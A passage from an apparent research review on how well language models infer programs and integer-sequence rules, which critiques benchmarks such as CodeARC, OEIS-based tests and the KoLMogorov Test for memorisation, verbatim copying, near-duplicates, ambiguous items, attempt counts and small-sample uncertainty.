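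The limit applies to when the method stops, but its answer can still be wrong. The method returns the correct behaviour only if no behaviour with a higher initial probability fits all the answers. If training made a wrong rule much more likely than the right one, the method may stop at the wrong rule too early. The proof also assumes exact probabilities over all programs, while the real method uses a limited sample that may not contain a one-in-a-million program.

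The table compares the original CodeARC procedure with the new method, both starting from ten examples and with function names hidden.

| Model | Original procedure | New method |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 12.5% | 17.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.2% | 27.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 15.6% | 32.2% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 11.3% | 33.2% |
| Ministral 8B | 26.4% | 22.6% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 29.9% | 41.5% |

The new method nearly tripled OLMo's accuracy without further training, so a low score under one procedure may be a poor measure of which programs a model can write. Ministral did worse with the new method.

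All six models were overconfident. The group of programs that a model initially favoured was correct far less often than the probability the model gave it implied. One would expect this if the models' training favoured functions other than the hidden ones in the test, though Chan and Cotterell point out that people may not find the hidden functions the most plausible either.

These models are small, so their scores are weak evidence of how well the strongest models of 2026 generalise. Wei and colleagues tested 18 models in 2025. The best, o3-mini, scored 52.7%, and GPT-4o scored 28.7%. Those results are also too old to show what current models can do.

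#### Whether the functions were new

CodeARC takes its functions from HumanEval+, MBPP+ and APPS, three public collections that range from beginners' exercises to competition problems. Code models have probably trained on many similar functions, and perhaps on some of the same ones. CodeARC hides each function's description, which makes the function harder to recall, but a model can still recognise a palindrome test, for example, from what it does.

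When Wei and colleagues replaced function names such as "is_palindrome" with a generic label, accuracy fell for every model, from 59.5% to 52.7% for o3-mini and from 37.8% to 28.7% for GPT-4o. The benchmark mainly tests whether a model can identify a familiar kind of function from examples, which is useful but not a sufficient test of how it handles unfamiliar patterns.

The same researchers tried to improve results by fine-tuning. They started with 50 functions that were not in the test and had GPT-4o write thousands more, of which they kept 5,405. GPT-4o then worked through these tasks while able to see the hidden code, choosing inputs and explaining its reasons. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on the records of this work, without showing it the hidden code.

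| Test version | Before fine-tuning | After | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names shown | 19.3% | 25.3% | 31% |
| Names hidden | 13.7% | 15.0% | 9.5% |

The gain of "up to 31%" in the paper's summary is a gain of 6 percentage points on the version with names. With names hidden, the model solved only about 15 more functions out of 1,114, which could be chance. Much of what it learned may have been how to use a name together with the examples. That would help with many practical tasks, but not with number sequences that come without names.

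### Recognising a sequence or finding its rule

In August 2026, Ganeshan published a test of how far success on OEIS sequences depends on recognising them. He sorted 60 sequences by the results of his exact procedure for finding recurrences. For the "clean" sequences, the procedure found a recurrence and never changed it. For the "revising" sequences, it had to replace an early recurrence with another. For the "wilderness" sequences, a recurrence fitted the opening terms but none fitted the whole sequence, even with at least 40 terms available.

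Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B received the first 20 terms of each sequence. They had to predict the next three terms, give a formula or report that they had found none, rate their confidence from 1 to 5, and indicate whether they recognised the sequence. Twenty terms should usually have been enough to identify the clean sequences, according to the identifiability formula described earlier.

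The first two columns of results show correct continuations of clean sequences. The last two show confident errors, meaning wrong continuations with a confidence of 4 or 5.

| Model | Correct, recognised | Correct, not recognised | Confident errors, clean | Confident errors, wilderness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8 of 10 | 4 of 7 | 3 of 17 | 2 of 17 |
| GPT-4o | 4 of 11 | 4 of 9 | 9 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
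| Llama 3.3 70B | 5 of 6 | 0 of 14 | 13 of 20 | 4 of 19 |

Llama correctly continued five of the six sequences it reported recognising and none of the others. If recognition were unrelated to accuracy, all five correct answers would fall among those six sequences only about once in 2,600 times. The difference in Claude's accuracy between recognised and unrecognised sequences is small enough to be chance, and GPT-4o did no better on sequences it reported recognising.

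Ganeshan concludes that Llama was retrieving OEIS entries. That may be right, but famous sequences also tend to be simple, so Llama may have solved those six partly because they were easy. The study also relied on the models' own output to determine whether they recognised a sequence. A better comparison would keep the rule the same and vary how famous the sequence is, for example by testing the Fibonacci numbers against the same recurrence started from 17 and 5, which gives 17, 5, 22, 27, 49.

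#### Why confident errors were commoner on easy sequences

On the wilderness sequences, Claude reported finding no formula in 65% of cases, Llama in 89% and GPT-4o in 95%. These results refuted Ganeshan's prediction, made before the test, that the models would be confidently wrong on those sequences. All three models made confident errors more often on the clean sequences than on the wilderness ones, although for Claude the difference was a single sequence.

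His explanation is that the models retrieve answers to well-known sequences instead of working them out, and that retrieval makes them confident. Llama's results fit this explanation poorly. It made only one mistake on the clean sequences it recognised, so at least 12 of its 13 confident errors were on sequences it did not report recognising. Retrieval could explain more of GPT-4o's errors, at least four of which were on sequences it recognised.

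A simpler explanation is that clean sequences look regular. When a sequence grows steadily, a model may confidently give a plausible but wrong rule. Fewer rules seem to fit an irregular sequence, so the model is more likely to report that it found none. If so, the model's confidence depends mostly on how orderly the sequence looks, which is a poor guide to whether its rule is right.

The test was small, with one attempt per sequence, and 12 of the 180 requests failed. The models continued the sequences and gave formulas rather than programs. Running code to check each proposed rule against the 20 visible terms might have removed many of the confident errors.

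### Writing code from a description

Other tests use OEIS sequences but give the model a description of each one. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models with Integer Sequence Generation Tasks*, O'Malley, Bhattarai and colleagues (2024) supplied the name and comments from the OEIS entry but not the listed terms. The model had to write a Python program that takes a position n and outputs the nth term within a time limit of half a second or four seconds.

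Writing a program from a sequence's description is a different task from inferring one from its terms. One entry, for instance, consists of the primes p for which a square and a different cube both lie between p and the next prime. A model given that description only has to implement the rule efficiently, while a model given just 7, 23, 113 would have to discover the rule first. Success with descriptions is therefore no evidence that a model can find patterns, and a failure may only mean that its program was too slow.

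#### New sequences and remembered terms

The benchmark offers a useful way to look for memorisation. O'Malley and colleagues chose 500 of the oldest OEIS sequences and 500 recent ones published after a cutoff in July 2024. Half of each group was labelled "easy" and half "hard". GPT-4o wrote fully correct programs for 48.8% of the old easy sequences but only 28.8% of the recent easy ones. The gap was smaller for o3, a later OpenAI model trained to reason at length, with 74.6% for the old easy sequences and 68.4% for the recent ones.

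Old sequences have had more time to appear in training data, but they may also be more basic. Lookup tables, a form of verbatim program, give a clearer hint. The prompt forbade them, and any program that used one scored zero. GPT-4o checked the programs for lookup tables and agreed with a human judge in 95% of cases.

| Model | Lookup tables, recent hard sequences | Lookup tables, old hard sequences |
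|---|---|---|
| o3 | 12.0% | 16.4% |
| o4-mini | 14.0% | 25.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22.0% | 47.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 37.6% | 55.0% |

The models had not been given the listed terms, so they must have remembered, worked out or guessed the numbers they stored. Nearly all models tested on both groups used lookup tables more often for the old hard sequences, which suggests that they remembered many of those terms.

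These scores are now out of date. In the main set of results, o3 wrote fully correct programs for 68.4% of the recent easy sequences and 4.4% of the hard ones. A later version of the paper added GPT-5, which scored 56.8% and 4.4%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which scored 54.8% and 2.0%. GPT-5 Pro solved 32.8% of the easy sequences, far fewer than GPT-5. A difference in ability seems unlikely to explain the gap, so there may have been a problem in how its answers were collected or run.

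Sequences published in 2024 may be in the training data of later models, so the researchers suggest replacing them regularly. This is practical because the OEIS gains about 30 entries a day. But a new entry may still be a small variation on an old one. The example with squares and cubes, for instance, combines three of the most familiar ideas in number theory.

#### Other checks on recall

*UTMath* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tests programs on terms further along in the sequence, which makes memorised terms less useful. An OEIS entry usually lists fewer than 100 terms. For many of the 1,053 problems, the researchers ran the reference code for up to ten seconds and added the last ten terms it reached, going as far as the millionth. A stored copy of the entry would fail on most of these added terms. The best model at the time, o1-mini, solved 32.57% of the problems, again from descriptions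 rather than terms.

*ProgramBench* (2026) asks models to rebuild whole programs. In one test, they must use a different programming language from the original, which is meant to make remembered code less useful. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 did noticeably worse under this rule, but three GPT models each improved by 4.2%. Removing the benefit of recall cannot raise a score, so the change of language must have had other effects. The researchers suggest that models don't reliably choose the language they work best in. Because the change had other effects, the drop in the Claude models' scores is weak evidence that they had been relying on remembered code.

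## Measurement problems in claims of generalisation

A score can overstate generalisation even when every test item is new to the model. It can also fail to reflect generalisation that took place. A short calculation or one extra test will usually reveal the error.

### Verbatim programs

GPT-4o's highest accuracy on real data in the KoLMogorov Test was 83.8%, on audio in MFCC format. Yoran and colleagues read 25 of its correct programs for this format, and all 25 wrote out the sequence verbatim.

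The last column of the table estimates the gzipped size of GPT-4o's correct programs relative to the raw sequence. The estimate is the product of two published averages, so it is only approximate.

| Data | Llama-3.1-405B, accuracy | Verbatim share of its correct programs | GPT-4o, accuracy | Verbatim share of its correct programs | GPT-4o, program size / sequence size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
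| Audio, 16-bit | 35.6% | 84% | 69.5% | 96% | 1.54 |
| Audio, 8-bit | 15.0% | 96% | 36.4% | 96% | 0.89 |
| Audio, MFCC | 29.6% | 100% | 83.8% | 100% | 1.66 |
| DNA | 24.8% | 100% | 50.3% | 100% | 2.04 |
| Text | 6.5% | 96% | 54.2% | 100% | 1.52 |
| Generated | 33.3% | 20% | 44.7% | 20% | 1.56 |

(For Llama on MFCC, the paper prints 100% verbatim and 4% not verbatim, so one of the two figures is wrong.)

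About 97% of the inspected programs for real data copied the input sequence verbatim, compared with 20% for generated data. The high accuracy on audio therefore mostly measures how accurately models copy.

Accuracy and compression can also rank models in opposite orders. On MFCC, GPT-4o is right on 83.8% of sequences, but its correct programs are about 1.66 times the size of the sequence. A wrong answer is counted as about the size of the raw data, so GPT-4o's compression rate would be about 0.838 × 1.66 + 0.162 × 1, or 1.55. SeqCoder-8B is right on only 0.1% of these sequences, so its rate is close to 1.00. SeqCoder-8B gets the better (lower) rate because a wrong answer is counted as smaller than a bulky program that copies the sequence.

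Longer sequences had a similar effect on Llama-3.1-405B. Its accuracy on 8-bit audio fell from 47.1% for sequences of 16 numbers to 14.2% for sequences of 128, while its correct programs went from 3.20 to 1.67 times the size of the gzipped sequence. This ratio probably fell because the fixed parts of a program matter less when the sequence is long, so the lower ratio doesn't mean that the model found more patterns.

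Compression does not reliably identify programs that store a sequence verbatim. Nearly all of GPT-4o's programs for 8-bit audio did this, yet they were smaller than the raw data. Its programs for generated sequences were larger than the raw data, even though they mostly used real patterns. Gzip can shrink a stored list that repeats a few values, as 8-bit audio often does, and this saving is then credited to the program. The generated sequences are also shorter, so the surrounding code adds proportionally more. A fairer test would encode a simple verbatim program for the same sequence in the same way and credit the model only with any further saving.

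Programs that store a sequence verbatim can be hard to spot. Llama sometimes cut a sequence into pieces and rejoined them, or gave a frequent number its own variable name. For Wikipedia text, it wrote out the passage in English and converted the letters to numbers, which still stores all the data. One such program failed because it changed capitals to lower case. Yoran and colleagues attribute more than a third of the errors on real data to failed copying of this general kind.

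One could instead measure the share of output numbers that come directly from stored constants. In the six-line program from the opening example, the fixed list supplies 22 of the 74 numbers, or 30%, while in a verbatim program the share is 100%. For sequences that continue by a rule, a simpler test is to run the program past the terms the model saw. Silva uses this test to decide whether a program has captured structure.

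### The effect of the program prior

A program's size depends on its encoding. The line `seq_2=range(110, 173, 3)` produces 22 numbers that take 176 bits in raw form. As text, the line has 24 characters and takes 192 bits, which is more than the data it replaces. Under the prior that Yoran and colleagues made for their DSL, the same line takes 24 bits.

The compression rate measured for SeqCoder-1.5B depends heavily on how its programs are encoded. On generated sequences, the rate is 5.26 when the programs are stored as plain text and 0.59 after gzip (lower is better). The baselines for the same data are 0.45 for the language model with arithmetic coding, 0.94 for gzip on one sequence at a time, and 0.59 for gzip on the whole megabyte. SeqCoder beats all three only when its programs are encoded using the DSL's own prior.

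Whether the gzipped programs beat gzip depends on which of gzip's two figures they are compared with. The sequences average 76 bytes, so a rate of 5.26 means about 400 bytes of program text per sequence, and the gzipped rate of 0.59 means about 45 bytes. Gzip could hardly reduce a single 400-byte program to 45 bytes, since its header and checksum alone take 18. The researchers presumably compressed many programs together, in which case the fair comparison is with gzip on the whole megabyte, where the two tie.

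Using a prior designed for the task is legitimate if it is fixed before the test. But this prior contains a lot of information about the generated data, including the functions that produced it and the range of the numbers. Its success shows that a model can compress well when the encoding matches the source. Researchers making a claim about unfamiliar sources should report results under several priors and check whether the ranking stays the same.

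#### What "cannot be gamed" covers

Yoran and colleagues write that the compression metric "cannot be gamed". This is true in an important but limited sense. Anyone can run the program and compare every number, so an incorrect program cannot pass as correct. A program that just lists the sequence verbatim also achieves no compression under the DSL's prior, because it is slightly longer than the raw sequence.

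The claim does not cover the choice of prior or data stored outside the program. Suppose the interpreter had a built-in function `f()` that printed one of the 128-number test sequences. A program that called it would need only three characters and would score about 0.02. To rule this out, a score would have to count the size of the interpreter and its libraries. The paper's scores do not count the size of the Python standard library, and they ignore running time apart from a five-second limit.

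The metric also cannot be used to tell whether a model inferred a program or remembered it. Memorising a short program for a sequence helps a model a great deal, whereas memorising only the sequence helps little because the program still has to produce all of it. The researchers acknowledge in a footnote that models trained on synthetic data or by reinforcement learning could rely on memorisation.

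### Duplicates and equivalent programs

Yoran and colleagues kept every evaluation sequence out of the training pairs. This removes exact copies but leaves near-duplicates. If training includes the range from 10 to 40, a test item with the range from 11 to 41 still counts as new, even though its program differs in only two numbers. Excluding exact copies is therefore enough to support a claim about new sequences, but not new patterns.

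Comparing the text of programs also misses overlap between programs that look different but always give the same result, such as x + x and 2x. If x + x is in the training data and 2x is in the test, a text comparison finds no overlap, but a model can get full marks by writing x + x from memory. The arithmetic grammar of Voigt and colleagues has no numerals, but it can still express 2x as (exp(x − x) + exp(x − x)) × x, which reaches the limit of six operators. In their count of programs with up to four operators, the number of distinct functions grew up to ten times more slowly than the number of programs.

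Running programs and comparing their outputs can identify those that compute the same function, but the comparison needs enough inputs to tell different functions apart. For example, x + x and x × x agree at 0 and 2, so a check on only those two inputs would wrongly treat them as duplicates.

*What You Can't See Is Still What You Learn* (2026) uses a stricter split, based on the complete function each program computes. Its programs chain functions of the form ax + b, keeping only the remainder after division by 17. One held-out program applies 5x + 6 twice and then 3x + 12, which turns 2 into 16, then 1, then 15. The whole chain is equivalent to 7x + 1, so the program belongs in the test set only if no training program computes 7x + 1, in one step or several.

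Splitting the data by program text would probably leave many of the test functions in training, because there are far fewer functions than programs. The task has twelve basic functions, which can form 1,728 chains of three. Only 272 reversible functions of the form ax + b exist, so each one that occurs is produced by more than six chains on average.

Even a strict split does not show how close the test functions are to those in training. Nearest-neighbour distances can help measure this, but the arithmetic experiments showed that they don't explain why a model succeeds.

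### Reducible test items

A test may label items by the number of operations in the programs that generated them, even when shorter programs would also solve them. Suppose a model solves 90% of single-operation tasks but cannot combine operations at all. If a fifth of the items in a two-operation test can be solved with one operation, the model could still score 18%.

In *When Is Program Structure Required?*, Du (2026) measured this effect with programs that replace parts of strings. One program replaces "ex" with "azw" and then "wa" with "y", which turns "dzexa" into "dzazy". A single rule that replaces "exa" with "azy" gives the same result. Adding the example "wbawex" rules out the single rule, which leaves it unchanged, while the two-rule program turns it into "wbayzw".

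Du built 120 pairs of tasks this way. Both tasks in a pair came from the same two-rule program and had five examples in common. The sixth example either allowed a one-rule solution or excluded all of them. Two small open models had to write a program that fitted all six examples:

| Model | One rule is enough | Two rules are necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 67 of 120 | 12 of 120 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 52 of 120 | 15 of 120 |

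If half the items in a nominal two-rule test could be reduced to one rule, Qwen would score about 33% instead of 10%. Of its 67 successful programs for the easier tasks, 60 failed on both examples that Du designed to rule out single rules. Those 60 programs fitted the examples shown but behaved differently from the program that generated those examples.

The problem is sometimes smaller. In an archive of 1,008 earlier tasks, Du found only 23 with a one-rule solution, which would raise Qwen's score by about one point. But even carefully constructed sets still need to be checked. Ma and Anand found shallower answers for the example pairs in 6% of one training set that was meant to have none.

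The most reliable check is to try every shorter program. Du could do this because a useful rule must replace a string found in one of the inputs with a string found in one of the outputs. Both strings have at most three letters, so there were few candidates. The search is much harder for longer programs, because a second rule can act on text that appears only after the first rule is applied.

### When several rules fit

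Deceptive prefixes can also cause a grader to reject a reasonable program. The terms 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 suggest doubling, which gives 32 next. They are also the maximum numbers of regions formed inside a circle by drawing straight lines between 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 points on its edge, and six points give 31. A test based on the circle rule would mark the doubling program wrong, although that program fits every visible term and is simpler.

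A grader can also mark a wrong program as correct. For example, the sequence of whole numbers not divisible by 29 begins with 1 to 28. Ganeshan showed models 20 terms and scored the next three, so a program that just counts upwards would pass. It would fail a test that showed 25 terms and scored the next ten, because the 29th term is 30.

In Du's tests of three models, 21 programs written for two-rule tasks reproduced nine examples for their task, including all the ones meant to separate one-rule from two-rule programs, but none of the 21 used the original rules. Du also tested programs for these tasks on new strings that triggered both original rules. Qwen's and Olmo's programs gave the right output only 2–6% of the time, counting a missing program as wrong.

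Measured generalisation depends heavily on the choice of test inputs. Chan and Cotterell note that the input distribution determines where one measures agreement between programs. A random six-letter string from Du's 17-letter alphabet contains "ex" or "wa" less than 4% of the time, so a program that returns every string unchanged would agree with the two-rule program more than 96% of the time. A test should include many inputs that the intended rule changes.

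#### How to score ambiguous items

One remedy is to remove ambiguous items. Hernández-Orallo requires every rule nearly as short as the shortest one to predict the same continuation. "Nearly" means that the extra length is within what the shortest exception would add, as in "the odd numbers, except the seventh". Without such a limit, adding exceptions to a rule could produce any continuation. The shortest rule must also be shorter than a plain list of the terms by at least this margin, which excludes sequences with no useful pattern. The search for rival rules relies on a language model, so it may miss some.

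Another remedy is to score the probabilities a model assigns. Suppose the five terms above continue with 32 in nine cases out of ten and with 31 in the tenth. One model always answers 32. Another gives the two answers their true probabilities and picks between them accordingly. If answers are marked right or wrong, the first model scores 90% and the second 82%. If the score is instead the average number of bits needed to encode the true next term, the second model needs 0.47 bits, while the first receives an infinite penalty because it gave 31 zero probability.

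*Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference* (2026) compares models' predictions on short binary sequences with the exact probability of each possible next symbol under a chosen prior over programs. Those probabilities depend on the prior, so a model with a different one can lose credit for a reasonable guess.

### The number of attempts

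A model's rank can depend on how many attempts it gets. Suppose model A solves the same 30% of problems on every attempt and never solves the rest, while model B has a 2% chance of solving any problem on each attempt. Model A scores 30% on both pass@1 and pass@64, while model B scores 2% on pass@1 and 73% on pass@64. Reporting only one of these metrics would hide that A reliably solves some of the problems while B occasionally solves any of them.

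The ranking of two models can change with the number of attempts allowed per problem. In the arithmetic experiments, the behaviour-sampled model had a higher average than the structure-sampled one at pass@1, but a lower average at pass@10. Researchers should report pass@k for several values of k and compare models at the same value. They should also give a simple random search the same number of attempts, since it might solve some problems too with enough attempts.

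A system that has to reproduce a visible sequence can run each program it generates and keep one that works. If it has to predict hidden terms, it can't check which of the programs that fit the visible terms is right. Pass@64 counts a problem as solved if any of 64 sampled programs is correct, so it overstates what a user would get on this second task.

A model may have some ability even if it solves none of the test problems in 64 attempts at each. Before reinforcement learning, Qu's Gemma model solved none of 150 held-out problems but 6 of 2,000 training problems, or 0.3%. If it solved held-out problems at the same rate, it would have a 64% chance of solving none of the 150.

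Leaving out programs that fail to run can also change a ranking. On MFCC audio, OpenAI's o1-mini was correct in 93.8% of the cases where its program ran without error, compared with 88.8% for GPT-4o. But more of o1-mini's programs failed to run, and over all cases it scored 81.4% against GPT-4o's 83.8%. With only 500 sequences for o1-mini, this 2.4-point difference could be chance. A score for programs that run helps explain why a model fails, but rankings should use the score over all cases.

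### Test items that are harder as well as newer

A model may score lower on unfamiliar patterns because they are harder as well as because they are unfamiliar. A control model trained on those patterns can separate the two causes. Suppose a model trained on ranges scores 80% on new ranges and 40% on interleavings. If a control model trained on the same number of interleavings scores 50% on interleavings, then roughly 30 points of the 40-point drop come from difficulty and 10 from unfamiliarity.

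Matching the items helps when such a control takes too many resources. SeqCoder-8B scored 92.5% on generated sequences and 0.1% on audio, but the generated sequences averaged 76 numbers and the audio sequences about 128. In the test where both had 64 numbers, the smaller model still scored 80 points lower on audio, so length alone cannot explain the gap. But sequences of equal length can need programs of very different sizes. The binary-sequence test described above therefore balances its items by length and, within each length, by how many bits they take to encode.

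### Small samples

In Ganeshan's test, Llama 3.3 70B continued none of the 14 clean sequences that it did not report recognising. The usual formula for a margin of error gives zero here, which would mean complete certainty. A better method asks what true success rate p would make 0 out of 14 very unlikely. The chance of 14 failures is (1 − p)¹⁴, and setting it to 2.5% gives

p = 1 − 0.025^(1/14) = 0.232.

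Llama failed on all 14 sequences that it did not report recognising, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 0% to 23% for its success rate. It might therefore be able to continue about one in five such sequences and still have failed on all 14. Llama correctly continued 5 of the 6 sequences it did report recognising, which gives an interval of 36% to nearly 100%. The two intervals do not overlap, so the difference is probably real, but the test is too small to support Ganeshan's claim that Llama's performance is entirely recall.

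The same calculation applies to GPT-4o's MFCC programs. All 25 inspected were verbatim, but the true share could be as low as 86%. GPT-4o might therefore have used some pattern in up to 14% of its correct MFCC programs, or about 12% of all the MFCC sequences. The real figure is probably much lower, because 123 of the 125 programs inspected across the five types of real data were verbatim.

Variation between training runs is a different kind of uncertainty from sampling error. Voigt and colleagues report 19.3% ± 0.5 for one of their models, where 0.5 is the spread over five runs. The sampling error from using only 1,000 test problems can be more than twice as large. In their experiment without equivalent programs, they also report 19% higher first-attempt accuracy on unfamiliar behaviours. The scores were about 0.1% and 0.2%, or one or two problems in 1,000, so the relative gain means very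 little.

Testing many differences makes false alarms more likely. With six independent comparisons at the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 26%. Du widened the intervals to allow for six comparisons and compared each task with its matched partner. The resulting interval for Qwen's 46-point drop is 34 to 58 points, which is still strong evidence that the two-rule tasks are harder for Qwen.

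### A checklist

The table applies six questions to the claim that SeqCoder-8B has 92.5% accuracy on generated sequences. The answers support conclusions about new sequences from a familiar generator, but not about unfamiliar patterns.

| Question | Answer for SeqCoder-8B |
|---|---|
| What is new about the test items? | Only the sequences, since the same generator produced the training data |
| How far are they from the training data? | Exact duplicates are excluded, but near-duplicates can remain |
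| What are the baselines? | A compression rate of 0.38, against 0.45 for a language model and 0.59 for gzip at its best; a search over short programs would be a useful addition |
| How does the score treat verbatim programs? | Accuracy counts them as correct, but the low compression rate shows that most programs used patterns |
| How many attempts does the model get? | One program per sequence |
| How uncertain is the result? | About half a percentage point either way, with roughly 13,000 sequences; differences between training runs could add to this |
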